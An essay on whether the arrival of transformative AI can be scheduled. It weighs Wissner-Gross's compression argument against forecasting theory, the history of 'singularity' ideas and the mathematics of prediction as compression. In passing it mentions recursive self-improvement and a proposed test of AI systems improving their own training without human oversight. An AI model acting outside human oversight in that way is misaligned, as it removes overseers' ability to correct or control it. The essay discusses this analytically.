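# Can the arrival of transformative AI be scheduled? Compression, measurement and the idea of an unpredictable singularity

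## The claim that the arrival of transformative AI can be scheduled

Transformative AI is any AI whose effect on society and the economy would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In July 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross argued in *How to Compress AI Timelines*, an essay in his newsletter The Innermost Loop, that people can set the date of its arrival. Most discussion of that date treats it as something to estimate. Wissner-Gross calls what is coming the Singularity, which usually means a supposed point after which AI-driven change outruns human control or prediction. He thinks it is "something we can schedule", and that the usual description of it as something that happens to humanity is a mistake.

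His reason is that intelligence is compression, the description of data in fewer bits. He argues that anyone who takes this literally can treat the arrival date as a matter of engineering rather than prophecy. Two questions then remain: "How hard can you squeeze, and how well can you see the squeeze?" He is asking how far developers can push compression and how well they can observe the effects.

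Wissner-Gross describes himself on his website as a computer scientist, entrepreneur, adviser and investor. He has taught at Harvard and MIT, and has founded, advised or invested in more than 36 technology companies.

### How developers make and test a language model

The systems at issue are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text, divided into short pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers build these models in two stages.

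The first stage is pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and at each position the training program compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that follows. It then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the model gives the correct token a slightly higher probability. After a great many adjustments, the developers have a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant.

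A model's score in pretraining is its loss, an average per token of text that is lower when the model gives the true next token a higher probability. The loss is also a compression score, because a program that predicts text well can store it in less space. An ideal code uses one bit for the true next token if the model gives it a probability of one half, and three bits if the probability is one in eight.

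In the second stage, developers train the base model further for particular uses. They may show it examples of good answers, reward it for answers that human raters prefer, or have it attempt programming and mathematics tasks where software can check the result. Customers use the model that results from both stages.

Developers use benchmarks to find out what a finished model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers, scored by the share solved. The loss measures how well a model predicts text, while a benchmark measures how often it succeeds at a certain kind of task. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy and society, which neither the loss nor a benchmark measures directly.

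### What Wissner-Gross argues

The essay is short and argues largely by analogy with physics. Wissner-Gross takes the idea that prediction and compression are equivalent from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 mathematics and from the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress part of Wikipedia. He observes that the training objective of language models is itself a compression score, so every leading laboratory is in effect running the same competition on a giant scale. Compressing information takes energy, by a result in physics called Landauer's principle, so he regards the heat of a data centre as part of the compression rather than overhead. He expects a model's internal structure to change in jumps under the pressure to compress, as steam condenses into water.

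Wissner-Gross relies on the Jacobian lens to see inside models. This tool from the AI company Anthropic reads content in a model's middle layers that never appears in its output. He compares it to the indicator diagram, which James Watt's steam engine company kept secret in the 1790s and which plotted pressure against volume inside a running engine. The diagram helped engineers build better engines, and thinking about engines led Sadi Carnot to the science of thermodynamics. Wissner-Gross hopes that looking inside models will lead to similar advances. He thinks a map of where a model's concepts form also shows where researchers should look for more capability, so the old separation between alignment research (getting AI to do what people intend) and capabilities research was never going to last.

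The lens is open source, so researchers outside the big laboratories can apply it to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. Wissner-Gross ends by proposing that they map the dense internal structures he calls droplets and feed these into the next model, as training data, as architecture or as a starting point. He also makes a testable prediction about grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples for a long time and then abruptly starts to generalise. He predicts that injecting structures distilled from a large model into a small one would make the small model generalise sooner. Repeating this transfer from model to model would be a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop more capable AI, which then contributes further.

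Although his essay is about scheduling, Wissner-Gross gives no year or range of years for the Singularity, no level of compression at which it would occur, and no estimate of how far present models have come. All of his practical advice is about going faster, and he doesn't discuss how anyone would delay the Singularity, so his use of "schedule" is closer to "bring forward" than to "set a date for".

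### Forecasting, scheduling and controlling

People often confuse these activities, and not only when they talk about AI. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a section of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's OTexts forecasting textbook, criticises the same confusion in business. It defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the information available, goals as what one would like to happen, and planning as working out the actions that would make the forecasts match the goals. It adds that organisations too often set goals with no plan for reaching them and no forecast of whether they are realistic.

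Forecasting the arrival of a technology, scheduling it and controlling its pace are different tasks, and a person may be able to do any one of them and fail at the others. To forecast the arrival is to state when one expects it, ideally with probabilities. To schedule it is to set a date and arrange the work to meet that date. To control its pace is to be able to make it come sooner or later, whether or not anyone has named a date.

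People can forecast solar eclipses but cannot change when they happen or how long they last. NASA's *Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses* maps all 11,898 of them between 2000 BCE and 3000 CE. Astronomers can also calculate to the second how long the ring of sunlight in an annular eclipse will last at a given place, according to Popular Science's *We can predict solar eclipses to the second. Here's how*. They can be this precise because they understand the motions involved so well. *Why does forecasting fail?*, a textbook chapter on forecasting demand, lists an understanding of the factors at work among the conditions of accurate forecasting.

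A bridge is the opposite case, because nobody expects one to appear without a plan, but the plan often gets the date wrong. Officials first intended to open the Gordie Howe International Bridge, between Detroit and Windsor, Ontario, in 2024. They moved the date to the autumn of 2025 and then to the spring of 2026, according to WXYZ's *Opening of Gordie Howe International Bridge delayed once again, officials say*. Workers had joined the two halves of the deck in July 2024. The last delay was political and came after officials had sent out invitations to the ribbon-cutting. President Trump had threatened to block the opening, and his administration disputed the terms for Canada to recover its costs from the tolls. Traffic first crossed on July 27, 2026, as Global News reports in *More than 270K crossings reported at Gordie Howe bridge* (2026).

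Such delays are normal. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* cites a finding by Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, that 91.5 percent of projects go over budget, over schedule or both. Some of these will have overrun only on cost, so the figure does not show how many were late. A report for the British transport ministry, *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, lists optimism, deliberate misrepresentation and economic incentives to see projects go ahead among the causes. It describes a remedy called reference class forecasting, in which planners correct an estimate using the record of similar finished projects. There is no such record for transformative AI.

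Still, builders have some control over pace. In Lansing, Iowa, construction of a new Mississippi River bridge destabilised the old one, which the authorities had to demolish in December 2025, leaving residents with a 50-mile detour. Crews switched to ten-hour shifts, seven days a week, and the new bridge opened five months early, according to Iowa Public Radio's *A much-awaited Mississippi River bridge is open in northeast Iowa* (2026). The case is a fair example of what Wissner-Gross has in mind, because the builders knew what they were building and brought the date forward by increasing an input, their working hours.

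People know the rate of earthquakes but not the date of the next one. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and the agency does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. By its standard, a prediction must give the date and time, the location and the magnitude. Seismologists can estimate the chance of an earthquake in a certain area within a certain number of years. USGS derives most such probabilities from the average rate of past earthquakes, assuming that the annual rate is constant. *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (Aagaard, Blair and colleagues, 2016) gives a 72 percent probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the region before 2043, or about 4 percent a year if spread evenly over thirty years. A resident can reasonably use that number to decide whether to strengthen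 her house, but not to choose which week to leave town.

The USGS standard also rules out false claims of success. People who claim to predict earthquakes tend to announce that they were right whenever an event remotely fits, even if the place or size was badly wrong. Someone who gives a date for transformative AI could do the same unless they also state what would count as arrival.

Most published work on AI dates is forecasting. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for example, predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. Its dates for that milestone were three to five years later than the previous model's, in significant part because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. They had revised their beliefs about the world, and nobody had decided to delay the milestone.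 Wissner-Gross makes a different kind of claim, which implies that the date depends on what people decide to do. The contrary view is that the singularity arrives from causes outside anyone's plan and that nobody can usefully date it. On that view, transformative AI resembles an earthquake but is perhaps even harder to predict, since seismologists can at least estimate a rate from past earthquakes.

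### The argument in five premises

Wissner-Gross does not set his argument out in steps. With transformative AI in place of the Singularity, it needs the following premises:

1. Intelligence is compression.
2. Compression responds predictably to inputs that people control, such as computing power, data and research effort.
3. People can know what level of compression brings transformative capability.
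4. People can measure progress well enough to tell how far they are from that level.
5. The relation between inputs and compression still holds once AI does much of the research.

The conclusion is that people can plan the date at which transformative AI arrives.

Some notation shows how the premises fit together. Let x(t) be the inputs developers have supplied by time t, and let L(x) be the loss, in bits, of the best model those inputs can produce. A lower loss means better compression. Let L* be the loss at which AI becomes transformative. The arrival date T is the first time at which L(x(t)) ≤ L*.

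Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model today needs 0.80 bits per character to encode unseen text, that AI becomes transformative at 0.70, and that every doubling of computing power removes 0.02 bits. Transformative AI is then five doublings away, which takes five years if developers double their computing power once a year and two and a half if they double it every six months. An onlooker who knows these numbers and can observe the rate of doubling can forecast when transformative AI will arrive, while someone who can choose the rate can also schedule it.

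Each premise supplies part of this calculation. The premise that intelligence is compression makes loss the right quantity to track. The second premise supplies the function L and puts x(t) under human control. The third supplies the threshold L*. If the true threshold in the example were 0.66, developers would need seven doublings instead of five. Measurement lets planners check their progress and correct the plan. Under the last premise, L remains the same function until T.

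Wissner-Gross states the first premise without hedging, insisting that intelligence is compression and does not merely resemble it.

He also states much of the fourth, since he makes the date depend on how well people can see the squeeze and offers the Jacobian lens as the means of seeing it. But scheduling transformative AI requires slightly more than he claims for the lens, because people need to measure how far there is still to go as well as see inside the model. An engineer could use an indicator diagram to see how his engine was performing, but he already knew what work the engine had to do.

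The second premise, that more effort produces more compression, is implicit in the question of how hard one can squeeze. The remarks about energy and data centres suggest what that effort involves. Wissner-Gross gives no rule for how much compression a given amount of computing power or data will produce. He also leaves unclear who "we" are. Canada paid the whole construction cost of the Gordie Howe bridge and still could not open it when it wished. Many parties likewise control the inputs to AI, and a single developer may not be able to set a date that depends on what all developers do together.

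The third premise is missing. Wissner-Gross writes about thresholds inside models at which he thinks concepts suddenly condense, but he doesn't propose a level of compression at which AI would transform the economy, or a method for finding one.

The fifth is missing too, although Wissner-Gross comes close to its subject. He writes that the field is moving from improving models to "improving the improver", and he wants researchers to speed up this shift. That would make scheduling harder. If AI systems discover better training methods, the same computing power will produce more compression, and the function L will change during the project. A date calculated from the old function would then be too late, though it would be too early if the easy discoveries ran out faster than the AI systems doing the research improved. To keep the date, a planner would have to know in advance how L will change,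 and Wissner-Gross does not suggest a way to know this.

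## What "singularity" means, and whether it is exogenous or unpredictable

Wissner-Gross rejects the idea that the Singularity is something that happens to people, but he names nobody who believes it. The best-known writers on the subject have used the word in different senses. Most thought people would cause the singularity, and several gave dates for it.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero, where it has no value. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down. Writers on technology have drawn on both meanings.

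### What writers have meant by the word

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of living were changing faster and faster. They seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it approaches no single value. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann meant the term in this technical sense. He describes the conversation in one sentence, which gives no date and does not mention thinking machines.

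Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still, causing what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

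Good also estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron, but he doubted that funders would provide more than about £100 million for the project. He expected that by about 1980 people working closely with computers would achieve enough to attract large grants for further work.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In a 1983 column for the magazine Omni, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry). His immediate worry was that novelists could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future.

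Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set out the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI, large computer networks, very close links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human mind. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that people would then have to discard their models of the world. Vinge regarded superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, but remarked that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of normal progress.

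The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes a smoother process in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, whose argument Fisher and Severini (2025) summarise in *Making AI Inevitable*. He argues that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve, but another technology with a steeper curve takes over, and that this succession adds up to constant exponential growth. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and extrapolates from it to a singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to fuse.

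Some people now apply the word to the present. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the singularity had arrived, although he described it as part of one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. That is closer to Kurzweil's sense of the word than to Vinge's, so a forecast of "the singularity" could come true in one sense and fail in another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, sorted these ideas into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, giving each a modest core claim and a stronger one.

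| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Predicting a smarter mind takes an equally smart one, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
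| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds create a positive feedback cycle | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky thinks that the core claims support each other but that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends a smooth curve of computing progress to 2099 assumes that the curve will continue after smarter-than-human AI arrives. A strong believer in the event horizon would reply that nobody can predict what such an AI will do, and a strong believer in the intelligence explosion would expect progress to be faster than the curve predicts.

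None of the strong claims implies that the date of arrival is unknowable. Even the event-horizon school, as Yudkowsky describes it, holds that the future becomes unpredictable after smarter minds are created.

### Exogenous, unpredictable and discontinuous

The event view holds that the singularity comes from causes outside anyone's plan and that nobody can usefully predict its date. These properties need not go together. A change is exogenous if its cause lies outside the system under study, so that choices made within the system do not affect it. Its date is unpredictable if nobody can say in advance, with useful confidence, when it will come. People who hold the event view often also imagine a discontinuous change, one that skips the intermediate stages.

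The distinction between exogenous and endogenous change is familiar from the economics of growth. In 1956, Robert Solow published a model in which output depends on capital, labour and the level of technology. Technology improves at a constant rate that is set outside the model. Saving more raises income, but in the long run output per worker grows only as fast as technology does. In a 1957 paper, he estimated that technical change, which his model took as given, accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour worked between 1909 and 1949.

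In Paul Romer's 1990 model, technical progress is endogenous, meaning that it results from causes within the economy. Firms pay for research because they can profit from new designs, and each design adds to the knowledge that later researchers use. If A is the level of technology, H the skilled labour in research and δ the productivity of that labour, then dA/dt = δHA. Technology grows at the rate δH, so it grows faster when more people work in research.

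Suppose technology grows at 2 percent a year, so that it doubles in about 35 years. In Solow's model, nobody can shorten the wait. In Romer's, a society that doubled its research workforce would raise the rate to 4 percent and wait about 17 years. Wissner-Gross's argument depends on the world being like Romer's model in this respect. But Romer assumes that research productivity, δ, stays constant, and Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that it may be halving about every thirteen years. If so, people could still affect the date, but they would need more and more researchers to maintain the same pace.

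Technology in Solow's model is exogenous but easy to predict, because it follows a smooth path. Tides also change smoothly, and a harbour master cannot control them but can look up the height of the water for any hour next year.

The exchange rate between two large currencies can be unpredictable without being exogenous or discontinuous. Traders set it by buying and selling, and on most days it moves in small steps. Nobody can reliably say when it will next be 10 percent higher than it is today.

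Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right was discontinuous, because all drivers had to change sides at once, but it was neither exogenous nor unpredictable. Parliament voted for it in 1963, and it took place at five in the morning on September 3, 1967.

Change can also be fast without being discontinuous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimetre but is still far too steep to ski. The post discusses Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Governments might find that much too little time to respond, even if no single month brought a jump.

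### Whether anyone holds the event view

Good certainly did not treat the intelligence explosion as exogenous. He thought it would be caused by a machine that people design and pay for, and he wanted them to build it early because he thought human survival depended on it. He expected funding to respond to results, much as Romer's firms respond to profits. His forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century was wrong, but he clearly thought that one could put odds on a date. He declined to guess the principles on which later machines would work, since other machines would design them.

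Kurzweil is the most confident about when the singularity will come, yet he also seems to come closest to treating it as exogenous, as something that happens to people. According to Fisher and Severini, he extends the law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang and has called the Singularity humanity's "destiny". If a law of the universe sets the date, developers have little control over it.

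Vinge predicted that the singularity would arrive within a range of years that has not yet ended, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also allowed that it might never happen, for instance if the brain turned out to be so powerful that hardware stopped improving before matching it. In a 1995 interview with Wired, which Elon University reproduces, he said he used the word "singularity" because things are completely unknowable beyond that point. This claim is about what happens afterward, so it is compatible with predicting the date, just as a physicist can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies without being able to see past it.

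But Vinge also thought the event that set off the singularity would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that they had only been tweaking some parameters. And he doubted that anyone could stop the singularity. He argued that even if every government feared it, progress would continue, because automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages, and a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

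He still thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions, and wrote, "We are the initiators." He compared this to starting an avalanche, where the right nudge may not be clear.

So Wissner-Gross is partly attacking a position that the people he attributes it to did not hold. They mostly agreed with him that people would bring about the singularity, and they were more willing than he is to name a year. But he does disagree with Vinge over control. The price of wheat results from the decisions of farmers and buyers, but each farmer has to take it as given. If Vinge is right about competition, each AI developer has to take the date of the singularity as given in the same way.

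An event view built on Vinge's argument is much harder to dismiss than the one Wissner-Gross describes. On this view, people cause the singularity and forecasters may be able to give a broad range of years, but nobody can choose the date, and the last step may be a change whose importance nobody recognises in advance. Better instruments for looking inside models might give some warning of that step. They would not remove the competition among developers, and open-source instruments that show every developer where to look for more capability could well intensify it.

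Uncertainty about the aftermath can also make the date uncertain, because people who cannot foresee a capability's economic effects do not know which capability to wait for. A forecaster can avoid this problem by defining the milestone only by what the machine can do, as Good did, but that milestone may come years before or after the economic one.

### Popper's argument that nobody can predict new knowledge

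Vinge's reasons for expecting a surprise are specific to AI. The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument against theories that claim to predict the course of history. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history insofar as new knowledge influences it.

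The premise about knowledge is less obvious than the one about history. To predict exactly what scientists will discover next year, someone would have to state the discovery now, which would mean it had already been made. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre retells an example of Popper's in which a man in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is, and the man invents it himself by describing the rim, the spokes and the hub.

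Popper thought the argument applied to calculating machines as well as people. No predictor can know its own results before it reaches them, and neither can a society of predictors. Asking a very capable AI for the date would therefore not solve the problem if the AI's own later discoveries helped determine that date.

Developers will presumably reach transformative AI through discoveries they have not yet made. If Popper's argument ruled out predicting the date of anything that depends on new knowledge, it would rule out scheduling transformative AI.

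The obvious reply is that one can predict a rate of improvement without knowing the discoveries behind it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, extrapolated the number of components on a chip ten years ahead without needing to know how engineers would fit them in. Yudkowsky illustrates the event horizon with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves nobody can foresee without playing at its level. But a weak player can confidently predict that Deep Blue will beat him. Vinge seems to have accepted both Popper's point and the reply. According to Fisher and Severini, he wrote in 1983 that the process leading to the singularity could not yet be predicted and that this was not important.

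Popper said that his argument did not exclude every prediction about society. He gave the example of economists, who can test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

The rate of progress is a better guide to timing when it comes from many small discoveries, because early success with some tends to offset delays with others. It is much less useful when progress depends on one idea. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, and nobody in 1900 could have predicted the date of the proof from how fast they were proving other theorems.

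Even with a good record of past progress, a forecaster has to decide how the curve continues. Fisher and Severini describe a 2005 forecast by Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, who fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected the share of people online to level off at about 72 percent. In the United States, the share is now about 92 percent and still rising. Modis had presented his figure as notional, but the case shows that a curve can fit past data and still give the wrong ceiling for growth.

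The reply therefore refutes the claim that nobody can date anything that depends on discovery. Whether it saves the scheduling claim depends on what is still missing from AI. If the remaining work is mostly more computing power and small improvements, planners may be able to estimate a date from the rate of progress. If it includes an idea that nobody has had, paying more people to look for it would probably bring the date forward, but planners could not say when anyone would find it.

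### How AI came to seem inevitable

Many people who expect transformative AI also say that nothing will prevent it. Fisher and Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, begin their history of this belief with the historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams generalised the rate at which coal output doubled into a law of acceleration. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

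According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge was the first to assert in print that a technological singularity was inevitable, and in 1993 he added the argument from competition. Kurzweil then based its inevitability on a law of the universe. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom rejected both men's arguments and relied on surveys of AI experts, which suggested human-level AI by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini suspect that the experts had absorbed the same ideas. In the more recent of the surveys they discuss, only 31 percent of the people approached replied, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. This is a good reason to distrust the surveys as a sample of expert opinion, but it doesn't establish where the respondents got their views.

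Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in the inevitability of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks, can be self-fulfilling. Companies and governments that expect someone to build it want to be first, and their race brings it closer. Fisher and Severini conclude that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

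On this account the date is endogenous, because people's beliefs about it affect how hard they work. Wissner-Gross could bring it forward just by persuading enough researchers that they can do so. The same mechanism could also delay it. Fisher and Severini hope that governments and others who recognise how uncertain the predictions are will see that they have some influence over the technology.

They go too far, though, in treating the dispute as one of philosophy rather than evidence. Forecasters can test a claim about the next few years by waiting to see what happens, even if nobody can test a law that is supposed to have held since the Big Bang that way.

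### Tests of continuity and rupture

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests of whether AI is following the course of earlier technologies or breaking with it. He would take any of the following as a sign of rupture:

1. Simple scaling models, which predict performance from inputs such as computing power, fail abruptly in many areas.
2. AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight.
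3. Harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it.
4. Computing power, energy and data no longer hold AI back.
5. AI overwhelms labour markets, education and law within months, before they can adapt.

Makrehchi found evidence on both sides in 2025. Scaling models still predicted performance reasonably well, and gains followed investment. But large models had generalised across tasks in surprising ways, and new models were spreading unusually fast.

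He also argues that history contains no true singularity. Societies eventually absorbed writing, printing, the industrial revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. They also absorbed the Black Death, which was exogenous, unpredictable and abrupt for most Europeans in 1347. So an event can evidently have all three properties without ending human affairs as von Neumann imagined. These precedents are less reassuring about Vinge's singularity, because none of them involved minds superior to human ones. Vinge compared his singularity to the rise of humans among the animals.

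The first test is the most relevant to scheduling, but it has two faults. It counts a failed forecast as evidence of rupture, although some quantities, such as exchange rates, can be hard to forecast and still move gradually. It also ignores the direction of the error. If AI progress suddenly stalled, scaling models would fail in many areas at once, and Makrehchi's test would count the stall as evidence for a singularity. To use the test, a forecaster would have to choose a measure of performance, state beforehand how large an error counts as a failure, and distinguish unexpectedly fast progress from unexpectedly slow progress.

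## Intelligence as compression

A forecaster who wants to know whether AI is ahead of or behind expectations has to measure its performance. Wissner-Gross would measure compression, because he believes that intelligence and compression are the same thing. Many people who connect the two mean something weaker. They may mean that training a system to compress makes it intelligent, or only that systems that compress better also tend to score better on tests.

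A correlation is enough for forecasting, provided it lasts. Someone who sees a barometer fall can predict rain, but she can't make it rain by turning the needle. Scheduling requires more, because a planner who intends to bring transformative AI forward by improving compression needs that improvement to increase capability, and needs to know roughly by how much.

### Why predicting and compressing are the same operation

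A code replaces each possible message with a string of bits, and there are only a few short strings. If one message gets the string 0, no other message's string can begin with 0, or the recipient could not tell where one message ended and the next began. The string 0 therefore uses up half of all possible strings, and in general a string of n bits uses up a fraction 1/2ⁿ of them. The code that is shortest on average gives each message a share equal to its probability p, so that message's string is −log₂ p bits long.

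Suppose that two programs predict the text "Thirty days hath September" one word at a time. One learned from nursery rhymes, while the other considers only how common each word is in English. With invented probabilities, they might do as follows:

| Word | Rhyme predictor | Bits | Frequency predictor | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty | 1/64 | 6 | 1/4,096 | 12 |
| days | 1/4 | 2 | 1/1,024 | 10 |
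| hath | 1/2 | 1 | 1/65,536 | 16 |
| September | 1/2 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| Total | | 10 | | 48 |

The rhyme predictor needs 2.5 bits per word on average and the frequency predictor needs 12. This average is the log-perplexity. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N, it is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

which is the same quantity as the loss in pretraining. Perplexity itself is 2 raised to this power, about 5.7 for the rhyme predictor and 4,096 for the other. The rhyme predictor is therefore as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among five or six equally likely words. Developers often use natural logarithms instead, which multiplies every log-perplexity by about 0.69 and leaves the ranking of models unchanged.

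Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to turn the text into a file. The encoder starts with the numbers from 0 to 1 and divides them into segments, one for each possible first word, with widths equal to the probabilities. It keeps the segment for "Thirty", which is 1/64 wide, divides that in the same way among the possible second words, and keeps the quarter of it that belongs to "days". After four words the segment is 1/1,024 wide, and the encoder needs about ten bits to name a number inside it. A recipient with the same predictor can repeat the divisions to recover the words. As Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, apart from a negligible loss to rounding, the file is less than two bits longer than the ideal, however long the text.

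The conversion also works in reverse, so a compressor can be used to make predictions. If adding a word to a text makes the compressed file n bits longer, one can treat 1/2ⁿ as the probability of that word. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary program for shrinking files, to complete photographs from their left halves in this way, though the results were mostly noise.

The equivalence of prediction and compression is an undisputed mathematical result. Wissner-Gross claims more than this, and someone could accept the result but still doubt that prediction is all there is to intelligence.

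### Solomonoff's theory and the Hutter Prize

Wissner-Gross says that Ray Solomonoff proved the point, "roughly, in 1964". Solomonoff's theory describes how to predict a sequence without deciding beforehand what kind of pattern to look for. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The predictor discards the programs that fail to reproduce the data so far and combines the remaining programs' predictions of the next symbol according to their weights.

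Suppose the data are the digits 01 repeated fifty times. A short program that prints 01 forever predicts that the next digit is 0. Another program might print the same hundred digits and then a 1, but it would need extra instructions to break the pattern, so it would be longer and get less weight. Solomonoff's method averages the predictions of all programs that reproduce the data, but the short ones usually dominate, and Wissner-Gross describes the method as finding the shortest program.

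The theory comes with a strong guarantee. Let q be any rival predictor that a computer can run, ℓ(q) the length of its program in bits, and S Solomonoff's predictor. Delétang and colleagues give a more general version in which programs assign probabilities to the data, and derive

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

for any data x. The left side is the number of bits Solomonoff's predictor needs for x. If the rival's program is 8,000 bits long, the rival can save at most 8,000 bits, whether x is a page or a library. On a text of a billion words, that is practically nothing per word.

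But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. It would have to run every program to find out which ones reproduce the data, and some programs never finish. Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify those in advance. Running more programs for longer gets closer to the ideal, but nobody can tell how close. This is a serious limitation for a planner, because the theory defines perfect compression but gives no way to measure how far a model is from it.

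The Hutter Prize is a practical version of the same idea. Marcus Hutter, one of Delétang's co-authors, who built a theory of AI on Solomonoff's work, set it up in 2006. Entrants compress the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia from that year, without losing any information, and win money in proportion to how far they beat the record. The judges add the size of the decompression program to the size of the file, because otherwise an entrant could store the text in the program and submit an empty file. The winning entry in 2024 came to about 111 million bytes, or 11 percent of the original.

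Wissner-Gross writes that every leading laboratory is now running a giant Hutter Prize, but they would all lose under the prize's actual rules, which count the size of the model. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compressed the prize's billion bytes of text to 8.3 percent of their original size. The model itself takes up 140 billion bytes, and including it brought the total to about 14,000 percent.

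The comparison holds if the sender and the recipient both start with the same untrained model and train it on the text as they go. Each new passage can then be encoded in fewer bits because the model has already learned from the earlier ones. Besides the encoded text, they have to count only the training program, which is small. By this measure, a laboratory that trains a model on trillions of tokens is compressing them, but the recipient must repeat the whole training run to read the file.

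### Text models on images and sound

A compressor that had learned only facts about English should be useless on anything else. Delétang and colleagues tested this by giving language models a billion bytes each of Wikipedia text, small grey image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla compressed the images to 48 percent of their original size, compared with 58.5 percent for PNG, a standard image format. It compressed the speech to 21 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the audio format FLAC. (These figures come from the detailed results; the abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4 percent for Chinchilla.) Chinchilla was trained almost entirely on text, so it must have picked up the patterns in each piece as it went along.

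This looks like a general ability, and it is the study's best evidence for connecting compression with intelligence. But training on text alone did not produce it. A 3.2-million-parameter model that Delétang and colleagues trained on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia text to 17 percent of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

More recent work weakens the result for sound. Earlier studies used only 8-bit audio, according to *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026). 8-bit audio records each moment of sound as one of 256 levels, while a music CD uses 65,536. Delétang and colleagues had found that the language model Llama 2 also beat FLAC on speech from the LibriSpeech collection. When Long and colleagues tried Llama 2 on 16-bit LibriSpeech recordings, it shrank them by a factor of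 1.64, while FLAC achieved 1.74. FLAC compressed better than Llama 2 in 11 of their 12 comparisons.

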